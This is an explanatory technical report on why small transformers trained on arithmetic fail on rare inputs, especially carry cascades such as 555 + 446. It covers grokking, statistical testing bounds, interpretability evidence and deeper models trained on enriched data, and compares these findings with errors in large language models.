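# Failures on Rare Inputs in Small Transformers That Have Learned an Algorithmic Task

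## What counts as a rare-input failure, and why tests miss it

A transformer is a type of neural network, best known as the design behind large language models. Researchers also train very small transformers on algorithmic tasks, such as adding two numbers, sorting a list, or counting how often a symbol occurs. In these tasks, an exact rule determines the correct answer to every input, so a few lines of code can check any answer. This makes the small models convenient for studying a problem that large models share. A model can answer nearly every test question correctly and still fail consistently on a few kinds of input that the test happened not to contain.

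### Inside a small transformer

In arithmetic modulo 97, one subtracts 97 from any total of 97 or more, so 41 + 73 equals 17. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write such a sum as four tokens, the units that a transformer works on: the first number, a sign for the operation, the second number and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 96 is a single token, so the vocabulary has 99 tokens including the two signs. The model must produce 17 after the equals sign.

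Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the steps between input and output in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An embedding table turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position, a running total from which every later component takes its input and to which it adds its output. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head at the equals sign can collect information about the 41 and the 73. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the vector at the equals sign into output scores, or logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the answer, so the model makes an error if a wrong token scores even slightly higher than the right one.

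One example of a small transformer is the model in Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. It has two blocks of attention and MLP (GPT-3 has 96), four heads per block, vectors of 128 numbers, and fewer than a million adjustable weights in total. Nobody programs the rule into the model. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score of the correct token on the training examples.

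### Learning a rule from half of its table

The addition table modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Tian and colleagues, following an earlier experiment at OpenAI, trained a model on a random half of them and held out the other half as a test. After about 1,000 passes through the data, the model got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the held-out half stayed poor for much longer before climbing towards 99%. Researchers call this late jump grokking and still disagree about its cause. A model that had only stored its training sums would have no basis for answering the held-out ones, so this model must have learned something closer to the rule. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model on 30% of the table modulo 113 and found that it represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds them using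 trigonometric functions.

It also matters which half of the table the model trains on. Addition is symmetric (a + b = b + a), and Tian and colleagues built a second split of the same size that always keeps both orders of a sum on the same side. With the same model and settings, accuracy on the held-out half stayed low in all ten repetitions, each with its own split and seed (the random starting point of a training run). The number of examples can't explain this because it did not change, but the two splits differ in how much of the table they determine. Given the symmetry, a random half determines about 75% of the answers, while the symmetric half determines only 50%. When Tian and colleagues varied both kinds of split gradually, the model began to generalise once the training examples determined somewhere between 64% and 70% of the answers. They studied one task with one training recipe,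 so this threshold may not apply elsewhere. Still, the experiment is a good reason to ask about training coverage (which kinds of input, values and combinations of values occur in the training data, and how often) before asking about the amount of data.

Training on a random half of the cells also leaves no large holes, so almost every missing cell has neighbours that the model trained on. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) instead removed a 16-by-16 block of cells and trained five transformers on the rest. It concluded that even where grokking happens, applying the rule to a new sum may depend on having seen similar sums.

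### Residual failures and failure sets

A residual failure is an error that remains on some inputs after a model has learned to answer nearly all others correctly. Errors by the models trained on the symmetric split do not qualify, because those models never learned the task. A model's failure set is all the inputs in a stated domain that it answers wrongly. For example, in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) study a restricted kind of transformer whose computation converts into readable Python code. One of their tasks is to report, for each symbol in a list, how many times it occurs. They ran one model trained on this task on all 335,922 lists of one to seven symbols from an alphabet of six. The model got 42 lists wrong, and those lists are its failure set.

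Both qualifiers in the definition matter. The result covers only lists of up to seven symbols, not lists of eight. It also applies only to that one model, and a second training run with a different seed could produce a model that fails on other inputs. Running a model on every input, as Lee and colleagues did, is called exhaustive evaluation. It is easy for a table of 9,409 sums but infeasible for the addition of two ten-digit numbers, which has 10²⁰ possible inputs.

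Ten-digit addition also illustrates three kinds of input that discussions of these failures often confuse. The first is rare in training. Two random digits sum to nine one time in ten, so five given consecutive columns all sum to nine in about one random problem in 100,000, and a carry can then pass from column to column. The second is absent from training. Nearly every individual problem is absent, because a training set can hold only a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possibilities, but a model that has learned the rule can still solve them. The absence of a whole kind of problem is more serious, for instance if no training problem had a 7 in the third column. The third is outside the trained range, such as eleven-digit numbers. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that experiments on multi-digit arithmetic have made major advances on longer numbers without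 ever reaching perfect accuracy there. But a model can fail on eleven digits and be flawless on ten, so its accuracy at one length is not evidence about its accuracy at the other.

### Why random tests miss rare failures

A held-out test usually comes from the same distribution as the training data, so an input too rare to turn up in training is unlikely to turn up in the test either, as György and colleagues explain. Such inputs hardly affect average performance, but they matter to anyone who wants an algorithm that is right every time, and the test is least likely to catch failures on the inputs that training covered least. For such tasks, György and colleagues argue for exact learning, a standard that judges a model by its worst input.

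If a share p of inputs fails, each test input drawn independently and at random passes with probability 1 − p, so all N test inputs pass with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 10,000, this probability is about 0.905, so roughly nine in ten test sets of that size would reveal no failures. When N is 1,000,000, the probability drops to about 1 in 22,000, and the tester should expect around ten failures.

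In practice, the tester doesn't know p beforehand and has only the clean result. The same formula can be used to find the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, by solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 for p. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is about 3/N. This result is called the rule of three. After N clean tests, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3/N. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported series of operations without a serious complication and tended to conclude that the risk was zero.

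| Random tests (N) | Chance of a clean result if 1 input in 100,000 fails | Upper bound on the failure rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 3 in 1,000,000 |

So a model can pass a test of 10,000 inputs without error even if its failure rate is thirty times higher than the one in the example. For a real example, the counting model with 42 failures fails on about 1 in 8,000 inputs, so it would pass a test of 1,000 lists drawn evenly from its domain 88% of the time. Another counting program in Lee and colleagues' paper scored 100% on its sampled test but gave the wrong answer for a list of seven 4s.

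The 3/N bound has two limits. First, it applies to a rate, and even a tiny rate can mean many failures when the domain is huge. After a million ten-digit additions tested without an error, up to 3 × 10¹⁴ sums could still be wrong. For some classes of model, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) prove in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* that certifying exact correctness from examples alone takes exponentially many examples. Second, the bound holds only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. A shop that adds up prices ending in 99 will meet long carries far more often than a tester who picks digits at random.

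Measuring a rare failure rate takes more random samples than detecting a single failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random samples. The paper studies language models on school mathematics problems and finds that their failures cluster around a few input values. A tester who knows these values can therefore do much better than random sampling.

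### Token accuracy and sequence accuracy

Even when a failure turns up in the test, the scoring can hide it. Token accuracy is the share of output symbols that are right, and sequence accuracy is the share of answers in which every symbol is right. Suppose a model does 1,000 sums with five-digit answers and gets 400 of the 5,000 digits wrong. Its token accuracy is 92% however the errors are distributed, but its sequence accuracy depends on the distribution. If each wrong digit is in a different answer, 400 answers are wrong and sequence accuracy is 60%. If the wrong digits are concentrated in 80 answers that are wrong in every digit, sequence accuracy is 92%. If errors struck each digit independently, sequence accuracy would be 0.92⁵, or about 66%.

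The gap between token and sequence accuracy can be far wider in real models. The best baseline addition model in Lee and colleagues had a token accuracy of 75.12% and a sequence accuracy of 2.73%. Ranking symbols by frequency gave 82.89% and 16.45%. Models this weak have not learned the task, so their errors are not residual failures, but the two scores are related in the same way. Scores also depend on which output positions count, because filler symbols at the end of a short answer are easy to get right and can raise token accuracy. For an algorithmic task, sequence accuracy is the first score to check, since one wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong.

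### Five questions to ask of a failure

A rare-input failure has at least five possible explanations. They overlap, and more than one can be true of the same model.

A model can fail on an input because that input, or its answer, was missing from training. The program that failed on seven 4s had counted to seven correctly, but no training example had the answer seven, so seven was not among the labels it could output. The natural check is enrichment, which means adding examples of the rare kind and retraining. If the errors disappear, the original training data probably caused them, although retraining can also change the model in other ways.

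The training data may fit more than one rule. If no carry in the training sums travels further than one column, then correct addition and a faulty rule that checks for carries only one column back both fit the sums perfectly, and the training scores don't favour either. This explanation often overlaps with the first, because the missing inputs are what leave the choice open. But it also predicts that runs that differ only in their seed may settle on different rules, and so fail on different inputs.

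A model may fail on an input because its architecture cannot compute the answer. A one-layer transformer has only one round of attention in which to move information between positions, and some tasks may need more. Lee and colleagues distinguish what an architecture can express from what training will produce. Building a correct model by hand shows that a solution exists for a certain range of inputs, but training may never reach it.

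A model may have learned the right mechanism but carry it out imprecisely. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in attention add up over a long input until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable parameters and predicts accuracy close to 100% on short inputs, followed by a decline as inputs get longer. It matched most of their data from about 200,000 prompts but failed completely on one problem. They report a bad fit for the simpler formula (1 − r)^L, which gives the accuracy on an answer of length L if each output token fails independently with probability r. The data came from large models (two versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1), so the idea is still a hypothesis for a small transformer trained to add. If it is correct there, errors should become more common as inputs get longer,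 even among inputs of a familiar kind.

A model may also fail to learn a rare branch of the rule despite seeing many examples. Charton (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained transformers on the Collatz sequence, in which an even number n is followed by n/2 and an odd n by (3n + 1)/2. The models learned one class of inputs after another. At any stage, they were nearly perfect on the classes they had learned and below 1% accuracy on everything else. Charton attributes the difficulty to working out how many times each loop in the calculation has to run. If that is the obstacle, more data of the same mix may do little to remove it.

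## A one-layer adder that fails when carries pass through several digits

In *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023, published at ICLR 2024), Quirke and Barez trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers. The model answers about 99% of sums correctly, according to a follow-up paper. Its errors are concentrated in sums where a carry has to pass through several columns in a row.

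### The model and its loss curves

Each digit and symbol is a token, so the question 54321+77779= takes twelve tokens and the answer 132100 takes six more. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to produce the highest digit immediately after the equals sign. Quirke and Barez generated new questions at every training step, about 1.8 million in total out of 10 billion possible, so memorised answers cannot explain the model's accuracy.

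Quirke and Barez tracked the training loss separately for each answer digit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct digit, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and large when it is near 0. The losses fell at different times, and the loss for the first digit, which is always 0 or 1, fell long before the others. They concluded that the model learns each answer digit more or less independently.

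They then sorted the training examples by the calculation an answer digit requires. Some answer digits need only the sum of the two digits in their column. Others also need a carry from the next column to the right. A few need a carry from further away, because the next column sums to nine and passes on any carry it receives. The loss curve for these few was much noisier than the curves for the other two groups. The model had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column that sums to nine, but a high loss on sums like 445 + 555 = 1000, where it passes through two. The paper also reports a high loss when the carry passes through three or four such columns.

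Quirke and Barez had expected a problem with these carries. Before looking inside the model, they listed the sub-tasks that any correct adder must perform, and passing on a distant carry was the most complex and one of the rarest. A second model with a different seed and optimiser and a slightly different answer format had the same weakness. Two runs are too few to show that every seed leads to it, but they suggest that it was not an accident of one run.

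The final loss over all digits was only 0.009, so the average would not have revealed the failure. The paper's appendix lists a lower final loss for the sum-nine category (below 0.001) than for questions without carries (0.021), which is hard to reconcile with the noisy training curves. Quirke and Barez call the figures by category "not very informative" because the categories differ so much in frequency. The evidence for the failure therefore comes mostly from the training curves and the analysis of the model's algorithm.

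### The sub-tasks inside the model

Quirke and Barez located the calculation using ablation, which means removing a component or overwriting its output to see what goes wrong. Overwriting everything the model had computed before the equals sign did not harm its answers. The whole calculation happens in the six steps that begin at the equals sign, and each step mainly produces the digit the model is about to write.

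At each step, the three heads compute different things. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits modulo 10, so 7 + 8 gives 5. Another checks whether the two hundreds digits sum to ten or more, to exactly nine, or to less. The third checks whether the two tens digits produce a carry on their own. Overwriting the output of the head that adds digits raised the loss on carry-free questions from 0.05 to 3.7, while overwriting the output of either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

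The MLP layer then has to combine ten possible digit sums, three possible states of the hundreds column and two of the tens column, which makes 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP stores the right output digit for each combination, but they say they have not proven this experimentally.

If the hundreds digits and the tens digits each sum to nine, the thousands digit depends on the units column, but none of the heads supplies information about the units.

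### Working 555 + 446 column by column

The sum 555 + 446 = 1001 falls into this gap. On paper, one would start from the right:

| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

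A column whose digits sum to ten or more always sends a carry to the left, and a column whose digits sum to eight or less never does. A column whose digits sum to nine sends a carry only if it receives one. A carry cascade is a carry that passes through one or more such columns. Here the carry starts in the units column and passes through the tens and the hundreds.

Suppose a model adds each pair of digits and includes a carry only when the two digits in the column to the right add up to ten or more by themselves. The units digit is 1. The tens digits add up to 9, and the carry from the units makes 10, so the tens digit is 0. The hundreds digit is 9, because 5 + 4 in the tens column does not reach ten and the model adds no carry. The thousands digit is 0 for the same reason, so the model returns 0901. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) give this wrong answer in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction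 in Transformers* when they describe the one-layer model's failure.

The algorithm in the original paper, however, would return 0001. It checks two columns to the right, so it also gets the hundreds digit right. The tens sum to nine and the units create a carry, so the carry reaches the hundreds, where 9 + 1 gives 0. The algorithm fails only at the thousands digit, where it would have to check three columns. Both versions get the first digit wrong, but they differ in how short a cascade is enough to cause an error.

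Writing the highest digit first makes the problem much harder. A person starts with the units and needs only the carry from the column just finished. A model that wrote the units first could do the same, because it could work out the carry from the digit it had just written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains this for a column that sums to nine: if the answer digit is 0, a carry came in and goes on to the next column, and if it is 9, there was no carry. A model that writes the highest digit first has to work out the whole chain of carries without these digits. To write the first digit of 1001, it has to determine that the units create a carry and that the tens and hundreds both pass it on, and a one-layer model has only one round of attention to collect the digits.

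### How often carries travel that far

Neither paper calculates how often such sums occur, so this report derives the frequency by counting pairs of digits. With random digits, a column sums to nine with probability 0.10. The other 90 of the 100 possible pairs split evenly between sums below nine and sums above it, so a column sums to ten or more with probability 0.45.

A carry through two sum-nine columns needs three neighbouring columns, one that creates the carry and two to its left that pass it on. The probability for three given columns is 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0045. In a five-digit sum, the carry can start in the units, the tens or the hundreds. No two of these cases can happen in the same sum, because together they would need at least six columns. The total is 3 × 0.0045 = 0.0135, or 1.35% of all five-digit questions. This includes longer cascades, since a carry that passes through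 three or four columns also passes through two.

The same method gives the error rate for other algorithms that check a fixed number of columns to the right and assume that there is no carry if all of these columns sum to nine:

| Columns checked | Shortest cascade that fails | Share of five-digit sums that fail | Answer to 555 + 446 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one sum-nine column | 17.4% | 0901 |
| 2 | two sum-nine columns | 1.35% | 0001 |
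| 3 | three sum-nine columns | 0.09% | 1001 |
| 4 | four sum-nine columns | 0.0045% | 1001 |

Quirke and colleagues report 99% accuracy for the one-layer model. A one-layer model they trained to reproduce the earlier result made 12,621 errors on a million questions, or 1.26%. A model that used only the nearest carry would make more than ten times as many errors on random questions. The measured rate fits the algorithm that checks two columns, so 0001 is the more plausible answer to 555 + 446, and 0901 is best read as an illustration of a simpler rule.

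The match is close but not exact, since the 95% confidence interval for the measured rate, 1.24% to 1.28%, excludes 1.35%. If the test questions had uniformly random digits, the model must have solved at least one in fifteen of the cascades that the algorithm gets wrong. If the test contained extra cascades, the model beat the algorithm's predicted performance by even more. Two models trained with somewhat different settings may also differ slightly.

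A cascade can start in more places in longer numbers, so for an algorithm that checks two columns, the share of failing sums rises to about 3.6% for ten-digit numbers and 5.7% for fifteen-digit numbers. The losses that Quirke and Barez report also rise, from 0.009 for five digits to 0.011 for ten and 0.031 for fifteen, although loss is not an error rate.

The model failed on cascades even though Quirke and Barez had enriched the training data with them to speed up training, so the rarity of cascades seems not to explain the failure. They suggest that a small model lacks the steps and computing capacity to handle both ordinary carries and distant ones, so it learns the common case first and the rare one only in part. This is an assumption, and they do not prove that one layer is too few, but it fits the later finding that models with two or three layers, trained on enriched data, can solve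 long cascades.

### Do large language models fail on the same sums?

Large language models also write numbers from left to right, so they face the same difficulty. Early evidence on whether carries cause their errors was mixed. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) tested transformers trained on addition with 20-digit numbers, which were longer than those in training, and found that almost all failures involved at least three carries, including two in a row. The errors were concentrated in the two leftmost digits. *Tokenization counts* (2024) found no clear relationship between the number of carries and accuracy in the language models it tested.

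Counting carries is a poor test of the cascade explanation, though. Both 999 + 999 and 555 + 446 involve three carries. In the first sum, every column adds to at least 18 and so creates its own carry, which means a model that checks one column to the right gets every digit correct. In the second, two of the three carries depend on the units column. A study that groups sums by their number of carries could easily miss an effect of cascades.

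Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) propose in *The Lookahead Limitation* that language models add numbers using a one-digit lookahead. To determine whether a digit needs a carry, the model uses only the digit sum of the column to its right. If that sum is eight or less, it adds no carry, and if it is ten or more, it adds one. If the sum is nine, it chooses between the two at random, with equal chances. In 147 + 255, for instance, the tens digits sum to nine, so the model would write either 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit.

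They tested this on five sets of 100 three-digit sums. The table gives the share of sums in which each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens create a carry | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
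| Tens sum to nine, carry arrives | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to nine, no carry arrives | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The errors occur where the account predicts. A fourth model, Llama-3-8B, made almost no errors on these sums, but it writes three digits as a single token, so it doesn't have to produce the hundreds digit first. When Baeumel and colleagues gave it six-digit sums, which it has to answer in two tokens, its accuracy on the last digit of the first token dropped sharply if a carry had to cascade into that digit. The larger Llama-3-70B got this digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums where the column immediately to the right created the carry, and 48% of sums with a cascade.

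An experiment on Gemma-2-9B supports the first half of the account. Baeumel and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input. They replaced the activity of neurons associated with the tens digit on 347 + 231, where the tens create no carry, with the same neurons' activity on sums like 347 + 482, where they do. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8 points. So information about the tens column affects the hundreds digit as a lookahead requires.

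The second half, that the models use nothing beyond the next column, doesn't fit the accuracies in the table. Suppose a model ignored the units when it wrote the hundreds digit. Whenever the tens summed to nine, it would add a carry with some probability q, whether or not one was due. It would be right with probability q when a carry arrived and 1 − q when none did, so its accuracies on the last two types of sum would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, which is too far above 100% to be chance with 100 sums per type. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when the tens leave it uncertain, but if the model ignored the units, a tendency strong enough to produce 94% on one type would leave it with about 6% on the other.

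The models therefore seem to have some information about the units but use it unreliably. The paper's results from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property off a model's internal vectors, also suggest this. While Mistral-7B and the Gemma model were writing the hundreds digit, probes recovered the units digit with an accuracy of up to 24%, which is poor but better than the 10% or so expected from guessing.

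The predicted ceiling on accuracy also needs correcting. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a one-digit lookahead gets the first digit right 97.4% of the time, because it has to guess only when the digits it looks at sum to nine, one of 19 possible sums. This calculation treats all 19 sums as equally likely. With uniform digits, nine is the most common sum and occurs in 10% of columns, which lowers the predicted accuracy to 95%. Gemma-2-9B reached 98.8% without an example in the prompt, above both figures.

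The language models and the one-layer adder both have trouble with columns whose digits sum to nine, but they fail on different sets of inputs. A single such column can cause errors in Mistral-7B, while the adder handles one correctly and fails with two. The language models also make errors when no carry arrives into that column, as in 256 + 142, which the adder's algorithm always gets right.

### A coin flip at each close carry

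In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on much longer sums. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

Two types of error accounted for 87.9% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. Most of the errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were of this type, which is unrelated to carries. The other, which was the main type for Claude Opus 4.1, occurs in a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. Bie and colleagues call this a close carry. The model carries when the total is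 9, or fails to carry when it is 10, so the digit to the left is wrong by one.

They propose a very simple model of errors at close carries, in which the language model errs at each one independently with probability p. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, a sum with 15 close carries would be correct about 74% of the time.

Bie and colleagues tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically have about 75 digits. They chose p for each language model to match its overall error rate on these sums, so the test was whether they could predict where the first error occurred. If errors are independent, the number of correct close carries before the first error should follow a geometric distribution, in which the model has the same chance of error at each close carry it reaches without an earlier error. The match was often close, and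 best for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted at the last close carry, near the units.

The coin flip describes a pattern across many different sums, and doesn't imply that a model would give different answers to the same sum if asked twice. A deterministic model could produce the same pattern if its errors depended on details of the digits that are unrelated from one column to the next.

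### Where the accounts predict different errors

Three sums show how far the accounts diverge. Each of them has exactly two close carries. The table gives the probability of a fully correct answer under the adder's algorithm, the one-digit lookahead and the coin flip:

| Sum | Digit sums, left to right | Adder's algorithm | One-digit lookahead | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 + 446 = 1001 | 9, 9, 11 | 0% | 25% | (1 − p)² |
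| 555 + 443 = 998 | 9, 9, 8 | 100% | 25% | (1 − p)² |
| 545 + 546 = 1091 | 10, 8, 11 | 100% | 100% | (1 − p)² |

In the third sum, the tens column totals 9 only because 8 receives a carry, and the hundreds column totals 10 without one. Bie and colleagues define both as close carries, but in each case the digit sum alone determines whether the column produces a carry, so a lookahead of one digit is enough. With random digits, nearly half of all close carries are like this. Bie and colleagues count them together with the sum-nine columns, so their good fit is not yet evidence for the coin flip over a lookahead that sometimes fails. Comparing the error rates of the two groups would test this directly. The rates should be equal under a coin flip, whereas under a lookahead almost all the errors should be in sum-nine columns.

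The adder's algorithm assumes that there is no carry when it cannot find one, so it can err only by leaving a carry out. The lookahead and the coin flip also produce carries that should not be there. Bie and colleagues found both kinds of error in language models, which counts against a fixed rule that always leaves the carry out.

A model might also estimate the size of everything to the right of a column and round it to a whole carry, which falls between following a fixed rule and guessing at random. Such a model would make errors when the estimate is close to the boundary between two carry values. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication, describes an earlier finding that errors in ten-digit addition cluster near these boundaries and are very rare elsewhere. The same rounding model did not fit the multiplication errors. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that the internal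 states behind carry errors in language models lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, while those behind other errors are scattered.

On this account, 555 + 446 and 555 + 443 should both be hard, because their last two digits add up to 101 and 98, close to 100, where a carry begins. The third sum should be easier, since 45 + 46 is 91. Each additional sum-nine column brings the total closer to the boundary, so errors at the first digit should become more likely as a cascade gets longer. Under the coin-flip account, the chance of an error at the first digit should stay at p regardless of how many sum-nine columns follow.

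## Removing carry and borrow failures with deeper models and added rare examples

After studying the one-layer adder, Quirke and Barez worked with Clement Neo on small transformers that add and subtract almost without error. They first posted the study in 2024 and have revised it several times. The version titled *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2025) covers 44 models, and the current version, from July 2026, covers 46. The models work on numbers of 5 to 15 digits, and most have two or three layers. The study changed both the models' depth and their training data, so telling which change removed which errors takes some care.

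### Finding failures and adding more of them

Quirke and colleagues repeatedly trained a model, looked for kinds of question that it still got wrong, and changed the data generator to produce more of them. In the current version, this enrichment covers 60% of the training data. The generator alters digits so that more columns sum to nine, produces more subtractions with a negative answer, and more often subtracts a number from itself. The researchers made the last change because a model had put the wrong sign before the digits when subtracting a number from itself, writing −000000 instead of +000000.

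Random data contains very few of these questions. Two random six-digit numbers are identical once in a million questions, and a training run uses between one and four million, so without enrichment a model would see only a handful. Long cascades can be much rarer. In 1111111111 + 8888888889, a carry starts in the units and passes through all nine other columns. About one random ten-digit sum in two billion does this (0.45 × 0.1⁹). In an earlier version of their paper, Quirke and colleagues put the frequency of their hardest category of ten-digit sums at about 3 in 10,000. That figure matches 0.45¹⁰, the probability that every column creates its own carry, and such sums need no cascade. Full-length cascades are far rarer than that, which strengthens the case for enrichment.

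They also wrote test questions by hand for all the edge cases they knew of and kept the questions out of training. The loop's weakness is that someone has to notice a failure before the generator can produce more examples of it.

### Three marks for each column

The accurate models handle carries by marking each column "carry" if its digits sum to ten or more, "no carry" if they sum to eight or less, and "uncertain" if they sum to nine.

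An operation that Quirke and colleagues call TriAdd then resolves the uncertain marks. It takes a column's mark and the resolved result for the column to its right. The output is "carry" if the mark is "carry", or if the mark is "uncertain" and the result on the right is "carry". Otherwise the output is "no carry". For 47382 + 12618 = 60000, this gives:

| Column | Digits | Digit sum | Mark | After TriAdd | Answer digit |
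|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 2 + 8 | 10 | carry | carry | 0 |
| Tens | 8 + 1 | 9 | uncertain | carry | 0 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 | 9 | uncertain | carry | 0 |
| Thousands | 7 + 2 | 9 | uncertain | carry | 0 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 1 | 5 | no carry | no carry | 6 |

Each answer digit is the last digit of the total after adding any carry from the right to the column's sum. The ten-thousands column sends no carry, so the model can write 0 as the first of its six answer digits. An algorithm that checks only two columns to the right, like the one-layer adder's, would return 059000.

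The five-digit model that Quirke and colleagues mapped in most detail starts working on this chain while it is still reading the second number. It marks the hundreds column as soon as it reaches that number's hundreds digit, then marks the tens, and combines the tens with the units when it reaches the last digit. At the equals sign, it processes the two highest columns and writes the first digit of the answer.

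A one-layer model can't divide the work like this because its heads read only the tokens at earlier positions, not anything the model has computed there. This is why overwriting those computations did no harm in the one-layer adder. A head in a second layer can read those computations. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) found a related division of work in two-layer models of a different type, encoder-only models, which process the whole input at once. In those models, the first layer mostly adds the digits in each column.

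### Evidence for the algorithm

Quirke and colleagues tested their account of the five-digit model mainly by ablation. They replaced the output of each head and each MLP layer at each token position with its average over a batch of questions. The model's answers depended on 36 of these components, compared with 21 in the one-layer adder. The outputs of several heads that should mark a column fell into three clusters that matched the three marks. Patching the heads' activations also changed the carries in ways consistent with the algorithm.

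Patching showed that by the time the model writes the hundreds digit, it has already determined whether the tens produce a carry, but it works this out again from the two tens digits. It uses the earlier result only when the two results differ, which happens when the tens digits sum to nine and the units produce a carry. Quirke and colleagues think the model learned the calculation from the tens digits early in training, when it was good enough for about 90% accuracy, and added the correction later.

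These tests leave part of the mechanism unexplained. Quirke and colleagues had no tool for examining the MLP layers as closely as the heads, and at some positions a signal with two states would fit the results as well as one with three. In an earlier version of the study, they also wrote that a first-layer head and MLP at the equals sign combine the marks of several columns. First-layer components cannot read marks made at earlier positions, so the combining must happen in the second layer. The patching result supports the narrower claim that this first-layer head and MLP supply the carry from the thousands column.

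The evidence for the other models is less detailed. Quirke and colleagues checked automatically that all fifteen two-layer addition models contain the required sub-tasks at suitable positions, and concluded that they all use the same algorithm. One of the fifteen made 199 errors in a million questions, while nine made none. Either the 199-error model carries out the algorithm imprecisely, or the check for sub-tasks misses something that matters on a few inputs.

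### Borrows and the minus sign

Subtraction has its own version of the cascade. In 63217 − 23218 = 39999, the units need a borrow because 7 is less than 8. The tens, hundreds and thousands each have two equal digits, so each of them passes the borrow on. Quirke and colleagues found that the models mark columns in subtraction much as they do in addition:

| Mark | Addition | Subtraction, positive answer | Share of random columns |
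|---|---|---|---|
| Carry or borrow | digits sum to 10 or more | upper digit smaller | 45% |
| Uncertain | digits sum to 9 | digits equal | 10% |
| Neither | digits sum to 8 or less | upper digit larger | 45% |

The shares are the same for both operations, so borrow cascades are about as common as carry cascades, and rarity can't explain why subtraction was harder for the models. A likelier reason is that the answer can be negative. A subtraction model has to determine which number is larger before it writes its first token, and if the second is larger, it has to subtract the first from the second. It therefore needs two procedures and a way to choose between them.

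Subtracting a number from itself is an extreme case for this choice. Every column is uncertain, so no column shows which number is larger, and the answer is right only if the model treats a complete tie as positive. In the answer −000000, only the sign is wrong. This is consistent with a model that subtracts correctly but has learned the wrong default for ties, or none at all.

Models that do both operations also begin to estimate the answer's sign from the first digit of the question, because a number that starts with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. Quirke and colleagues note that this estimate is sometimes wrong, so other parts of the model have to override it.

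### Fewer than ten errors in a million

Quirke and colleagues set a bar of more than 99.999% accuracy, or fewer than ten errors in a million questions. In the current version, 29 of the 46 models meet it, if a model trained on both operations has to meet it for each one separately:

| Trained on | Models | Models that meet the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 16 | 13 |
| Subtraction only | 7 | 2 |
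| Both | 23 | 14 |

The three addition models that missed the threshold are the one-layer model, the 14-digit model with 199 errors, and a 15-digit model with exactly ten. The 15-digit model also trained for longer and from a different seed, so its lower error count is only weak evidence about the effect of number length.

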